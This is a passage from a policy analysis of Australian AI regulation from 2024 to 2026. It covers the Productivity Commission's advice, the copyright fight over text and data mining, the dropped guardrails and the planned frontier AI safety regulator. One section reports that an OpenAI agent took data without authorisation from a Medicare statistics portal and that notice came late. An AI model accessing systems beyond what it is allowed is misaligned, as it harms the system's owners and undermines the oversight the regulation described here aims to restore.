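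The Productivity Commission assumes that labour's share of income stays at 53%, so total wages would grow by the same 4.3% as GDP. If the share fell to 51%, total wages would grow by only about 0.4%, and nearly all of the gain would go to the owners of capital. In its interim report, the Commission hoped that AI would help people with less formal training do complex work, but acknowledged that some economists expect it to reduce labour's share and worsen inequality. Large firms may also benefit before small ones. In early 2025, 82% of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those with fewer than five.

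The unions also wanted workers to have more say over how employers introduce AI. Under section 205 of the Fair Work Act 2009, every enterprise agreement must require the employer to consult employees about major workplace changes that are likely to affect them significantly. Modern awards, which set minimum conditions for whole industries or occupations, contain similar clauses. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) and the United Workers Union told the inquiry that section 205 was inadequate for AI. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry and the Business Council of Australia disagreed. The interim report had described only the existing law. The final report added both sides' views but did not decide between them.

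The unions' concern about the word "major" is reasonable. Software suppliers often add AI to products that a business already uses, and a series of small updates may change a job greatly without any one of them triggering the duty to consult. The Commission's proposed gap analyses could show whether this happens often enough to justify a new law, but the Commission did not name workplace law among the areas to review. The ACTU, the United Workers Union and MEAA all opposed waiting for the reviews before making AI-specific law.

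### The copyright dispute

The debate over who should benefit from AI was most heated on copyright. AI developers copy huge numbers of books, songs, images and web pages to train their models. In Australia they generally need the copyright owner's permission, but Australian law does not apply to copying done overseas, where most training happens.

In its interim report, the Productivity Commission asked whether copyright law needed reform, including its licensing arrangements. It then sought feedback on a "proposal to amend the Copyright Act" by adding a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. Fair dealing allows people to use a work without permission for certain purposes, such as research or parody, if the use is fair. The Commission asked four things about the exception:

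- how it would affect the development and use of AI in Australia
- what its costs, benefits and risks would be
- whether it should cover all text and data mining or only non-commercial uses
- whether legislation or guidance should explain which uses are fair.

Johnson (2025) wrongly reported that the Commission had recommended the exception. The Commission had only asked for views, although calling the exception a "proposal" made it easy to misunderstand.

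Supporters of a copyright exception for text and data mining argued that copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea or information itself. The Australian Law Reform Commission used this reasoning in 2013 when it recommended that the law allow such mining. The European Union, Japan and Singapore have exceptions that can cover it, and American developers rely on the broader doctrine of fair use. The Productivity Commission doubted that an exception would affect large models, which developers trained elsewhere and Australians could already use, but thought it might benefit smaller models built by research institutions or medical technology firms. Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council of Australia, said that copyright law also discouraged companies from training or hosting models in Australia.

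Hundreds of submissions responded to the idea of a copyright exception for AI training. Publishers, musicians and collecting societies said it would let developers take their work for free just as a market for licences was emerging. OpenAI had already made a deal with News Corp, and another developer had licensed books from HarperCollins. Creators' groups also worried that AI would compete with the people whose work had trained it. Some wanted developers to disclose their training data, since owners cannot enforce their rights if they do not know who has copied their work.

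The government rejected the exception before the Commission finished its inquiry. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced the decision in a media release on 26 October 2025 and repeated it on ABC radio the next morning, according to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*. Her release, *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, said the government would instead consider a paid collective licensing scheme, clearer rules for material made with AI and a cheaper way to pursue small claims.

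Limelight's *Australian Government rules out Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception* reported that the decision disappointed the Tech Council and the Business Council, which had both sought the exception. The recording industry body ARIA (2025) welcomed the decision as a defence of "consent, control, and compensation".

In its final report, the Productivity Commission also concluded that it was too soon for a copyright exception. It recommended that the government spend three years monitoring the licensing market for material on the open web, the effect of AI on creators' royalties, and how overseas courts limit the use of copyrighted work. If those issues remained unresolved, the government could then set up an independent review of copyright.

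The evidence gave the Commission good reason to wait. Developers can license books, music and films fairly easily, but the open web has perhaps 200 million active sites, and their owners are often impossible to identify. More than 40 American lawsuits against AI developers were under way in May 2025, and a broad ruling in favour of copyright owners would make Australia's law less unusual. A copyright exception for AI training would also be hard to reverse, because repealing it would not undo the training already done.

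The likely economic benefit of a copyright exception was also small. Nobody had modelled its effect on AI investment in Australia. A British study estimated that a commercial exception would bring in an extra £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion of investment, which the Commission called very modest for an economy of that size. The Commission also said most of Australia's gains from AI would come from using models rather than training them. The $116 billion estimate therefore gives little support to a copyright exception, even though the interim report discussed both in the same chapter.

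The Commission was almost as doubtful about one form of the licensing scheme the government was considering. Under extended collective licensing, a single organisation would sell licences on behalf of all copyright owners except those who opted out. Developers would not have to negotiate with each owner, but the organisation would have to keep records for possibly hundreds of millions of websites and divide the payments among their owners. Developers could also avoid the fees by continuing to train their models overseas, if foreign courts allowed them to use copyrighted work without paying.

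## What the Australian government did with the advice

The Australian Government abandoned the mandatory guardrails in December 2025, four months after the Productivity Commission asked it to pause them. In 2026 it announced different binding rules, first for data centres and the use of creative work in AI training, then for the companies that build the most capable models.

### Dropping the guardrails

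Ed Husic proposed the guardrails in September 2024 as minister for industry and science. "Australians want stronger protections on AI, we've heard that, we've listened", he said in a release from the Australian Government (2024). In May 2025, days after Labor won re-election, the party's right faction dropped him from the ministry in a dispute over how many places its state branches should hold. The dispute was not about AI, but it left the guardrails without their sponsor in the ministry. Tim Ayres, a senator and former union official, became industry minister almost three months before the Commission published its interim report.

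Husic, from the backbench, kept calling for a single AI Act rather than amending existing laws one at a time. In August 2025, two weeks after the interim report, the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, held a three-day Economic Reform Roundtable with business groups, unions and experts. Danielle Wood, the Commission's chair, addressed the meeting on productivity. Chalmers afterwards listed ten areas of broad agreement, including making AI a national priority, but the meeting did not settle what would happen to the guardrails.

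In November the government announced an AI Safety Institute to make technical assessments, work with other countries on AI safety and publish research (Ayres, 2025). The government provided $29.8 million for the first four years and later stated that the institute "will not be a regulator". Without regulatory powers, the institute would depend on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

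The National AI Plan followed on 2 December. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, promised protections that were "proportionate, targeted and responsive to emerging AI risks" but left out the ten mandatory duties. Beyond existing law, organisations had only voluntary guidance, which the government's National AI Centre had published in October. In its final report later that month, the Productivity Commission welcomed the decision to rely on existing laws, "which the Australian Government has committed to do in its National AI Plan".

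### How much the Commission influenced the decision

Soon after the Commission gave its advice, the government followed most of it, using similar language. Both wanted to start from existing law and add proportionate rules where it fell short. But officials use words such as "proportionate" and "risk-based" for many kinds of regulation, and the industry department had even used "risk-based" to justify the guardrails.

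The government also did not make the explicit promise that was the Commission's most distinctive recommendation, to use AI-specific law only as a last resort. Ministers instead kept the freedom to "introduce targeted laws where needed", a much easier condition to meet. When the government defended its reliance on existing law in 2026, it gave its own reasons and did not credit the Commission.

Other causes could have produced the same result. The guardrails had lost their sponsor before the Commission published any advice on pausing them. Large companies and industry groups told the inquiry that they favoured delay, and they had good reason to tell ministers the same. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. His administration also objected to foreign regulation of American technology companies while Australia was seeking relief from American tariffs.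 These pressures are hard to separate from the Commission's advice, because business views and international developments also shaped that advice.

The Commission probably made the decision easier without being its main cause. It gave a new minister independent economic grounds for dropping his predecessor's policy, along with an estimate of AI's benefits that the Treasurer had already welcomed. This reading fits what happened later, when ministers changed course and moved towards mandatory rules within eight months of receiving the Commission's final advice against them.

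### The response to the Senate and the July speech

The government first restated the December policy in April 2026, when it responded to the Senate committee that had called for an AI Act. It gave a single reply to twelve of the committee's recommendations, including the three on such a law, describing existing and planned measures. It said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

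The response left open the possibility of new rules on advanced models. The government was considering where it would need to act as new frontier capabilities emerged, and the Department of Home Affairs expected AI to worsen existing national security risks and possibly create new ones.

On 15 July the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, went much further in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026). He announced a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory", and created an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate their design. He described the government's earlier approach as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", which is close to what the Commission had recommended. He thought it was a natural way to begin, but said AI now needed the kind of coordination governments had developed for civil aviation in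 the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s.

The July standards mainly covered data centres and copyright. In March the government had published voluntary expectations for data centres, and it now proposed to make stronger ones law. According to the speech and a media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, operators of large new data centres would have to:

- underwrite new power supply and pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
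- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out
- reduce their power use when the grid needs it
- minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

The Commission's reasoning would favour applying such rules to any large new user of power and water, since a smelter can strain the grid as much as a data centre. On copyright, Albanese promised that the law would give artists control over whether developers could train AI on their work and at what price. The Commission had advised the government to watch the licensing market for three years before deciding whether to change the law.

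Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Information Age called the speech a "significant policy pivot", and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) judged that purpose-built AI regulation was "back on the horizon". Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*, interpreted the speech as a decision to avoid hard regulation such as the guardrails and rely on softer standards. She was right that Albanese had not revived the guardrails, but a legal obligation to pay for new power supply is not a soft standard. Albanese also claimed that Australia would be first with a single national framework, which she considered overstated because the European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024.

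Albanese said he did not want to legislate "for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment. According to SBS, the Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that the Office of AI would have no statutory powers, while the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said it would create "more bureaucracy".

For everyday uses of AI, the government stayed closer to the Commission's method. On 20 July six ministers published a list of priorities. Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, promised:

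- a digital duty of care that would require companies to build in safety and address potential harm
- consultation on a second round of privacy reform
- work on AI safety through an existing forum of government, employers and unions
- a review of consumer law, covering retailers that use surveillance to set prices and AI agents that shop on people's behalf
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

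Most of these items involved reviewing or extending general law. The government had already said the framework for automated decisions would be technology-neutral. None of the items would have applied the ten guardrails to high-risk uses such as screening job applicants.

### The Medicare incident and the planned safety regulator

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human direction, took information without authorisation from a public-facing portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic public inbox. Albanese considered the direct effects minor but told reporters the incident was "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

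Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, with members from both sides of politics. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

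The government announced its own plan on 10 November. It would add safety and security duties to the Australian Standards for AI and create a regulator to enforce them. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed six duties. Frontier AI companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
2. identify and reduce major risks from their models
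3. notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
4. allow independent assessment of their models
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks covering governance, risk management and transparency
6. respond to changes in standards and rules as the technology develops.

The AI Safety Institute would assess the models, and the separate regulator could impose what the government called "significant penalties", though it has not said how large. The duties would cover every frontier AI company operating in Australia. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) added that companies would have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning model behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

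The same day, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies and accepted all of them. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the review asked the government only to consider mandatory reporting, so ministers went further than the recommendation required. The reviewers also suggested criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of regulation and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit the offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The government has agreed to consider both changes but has not committed to either.

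OpenAI offered to work with the government on the legislation. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI by attracting companies to train models there. She called existing copyright licensing arrangements the main barrier. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* (2026) lists both unlocking AI training in Australia and strong copyright protection among the office's tasks.

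### The committee's final report and the state of the legislation

The Joint Select Committee delivered its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee backed a safety regulator, noting Albanese's announcement, and wanted a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. The committee also recommended a mechanism for paying creators whose work trains AI models, with penalties for companies that did not comply.

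Some of the committee's recommendations addressed matters that the Commission had left open. Workers told the committee that managers often imposed AI on them, and it asked the government to encourage genuine consultation before employers introduce AI tools. Unions had wanted more, a stronger legal duty to consult. The committee also supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee wanted to reserve some computing capacity for domestic use and set conditions for companies that train advanced models in Australia.

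None of this is law yet. Although So wrote that the government "has established" the regulator, Parliament must first pass a law to create it. In July Albanese said he aimed to bring the legislation to Parliament early in 2027. In the accompanying media release, the government gave a more ambitious timetable, saying it expected the legislation to be "legislated early next year". Ministers gave both timetables before they added the duties for frontier companies.

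### How the new duties fit the Commission's test

The Commission would accept AI-specific law only if neither existing law nor a new technology-neutral law could deal adequately with the risk. It set these conditions before the Medicare incident. Its submission to a parliamentary committee, *Productivity in Australia* (2026), also predates the incident. The submission's published summary covers regulation, tax, freight and competition but does not mention AI.

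After the incident, the government identified gaps in reporting and criminal responsibility. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken too long to notify the government. ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Computer offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and that test is hard to apply when software does something its developer did not want. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

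Technology-neutral law could probably fill much of both gaps. Australia's reporting rules mostly apply to the organisation that suffers a breach. Parliament could extend them to any company that learns its software has entered someone else's system without permission, whether or not the software uses AI. It could also write the "failure to prevent" offence to cover automated systems in general. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. On the evidence so far, these two measures do not clearly meet the Commission's conditions for an AI-specific law.

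The case for AI-specific law is better for independent assessment, risk management and the reporting of misaligned behaviour. These duties are meant to catch dangerous behaviour before it harms anyone, whereas general laws on hacking or negligence usually apply afterwards. Parliament could write a technology-neutral law requiring safety tests for all software, but that would burden thousands of harmless products. The Commission accepted similar reasoning for cars. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials considered technology-neutral alternatives.

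The new duties would also reach far fewer organisations than the guardrails proposed in 2024:

| | 2024 guardrails | Duties announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | High-risk uses and general-purpose models | Frontier models |
| Who must comply | Developers and deployers | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Testing | Organisations test their systems and certify compliance | Companies also allow independent assessment |
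| Sharing information about problems | Along the supply chain | Rapid notice to the government |
| People affected by AI decisions | Notice and a way to challenge outcomes | No equivalent duty |
| Enforcement | Three options for legislation | A dedicated regulator with penalties |

The guardrails would have imposed duties on an employer that used AI to screen job applicants, but the November plan would not. An applicant who suspected discrimination would still rely on existing law, as the Commission recommended. The government has therefore departed from the Commission's advice mainly on developers of advanced models. Gradient Institute had argued that reviews of known uses would miss risks in the model itself.

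This narrower scope addresses the Commission's complaint that the guardrails would cover uses existing law could handle. The Commission's objection to an unspecified threshold still applies. According to ABC News, the government uses "frontier AI" for whichever models are most advanced at the time, and that group changes with every major release. A developer needs to know whether a model remains covered once a competitor overtakes it, and whether a smaller company that adapts a frontier model takes on the same duties.
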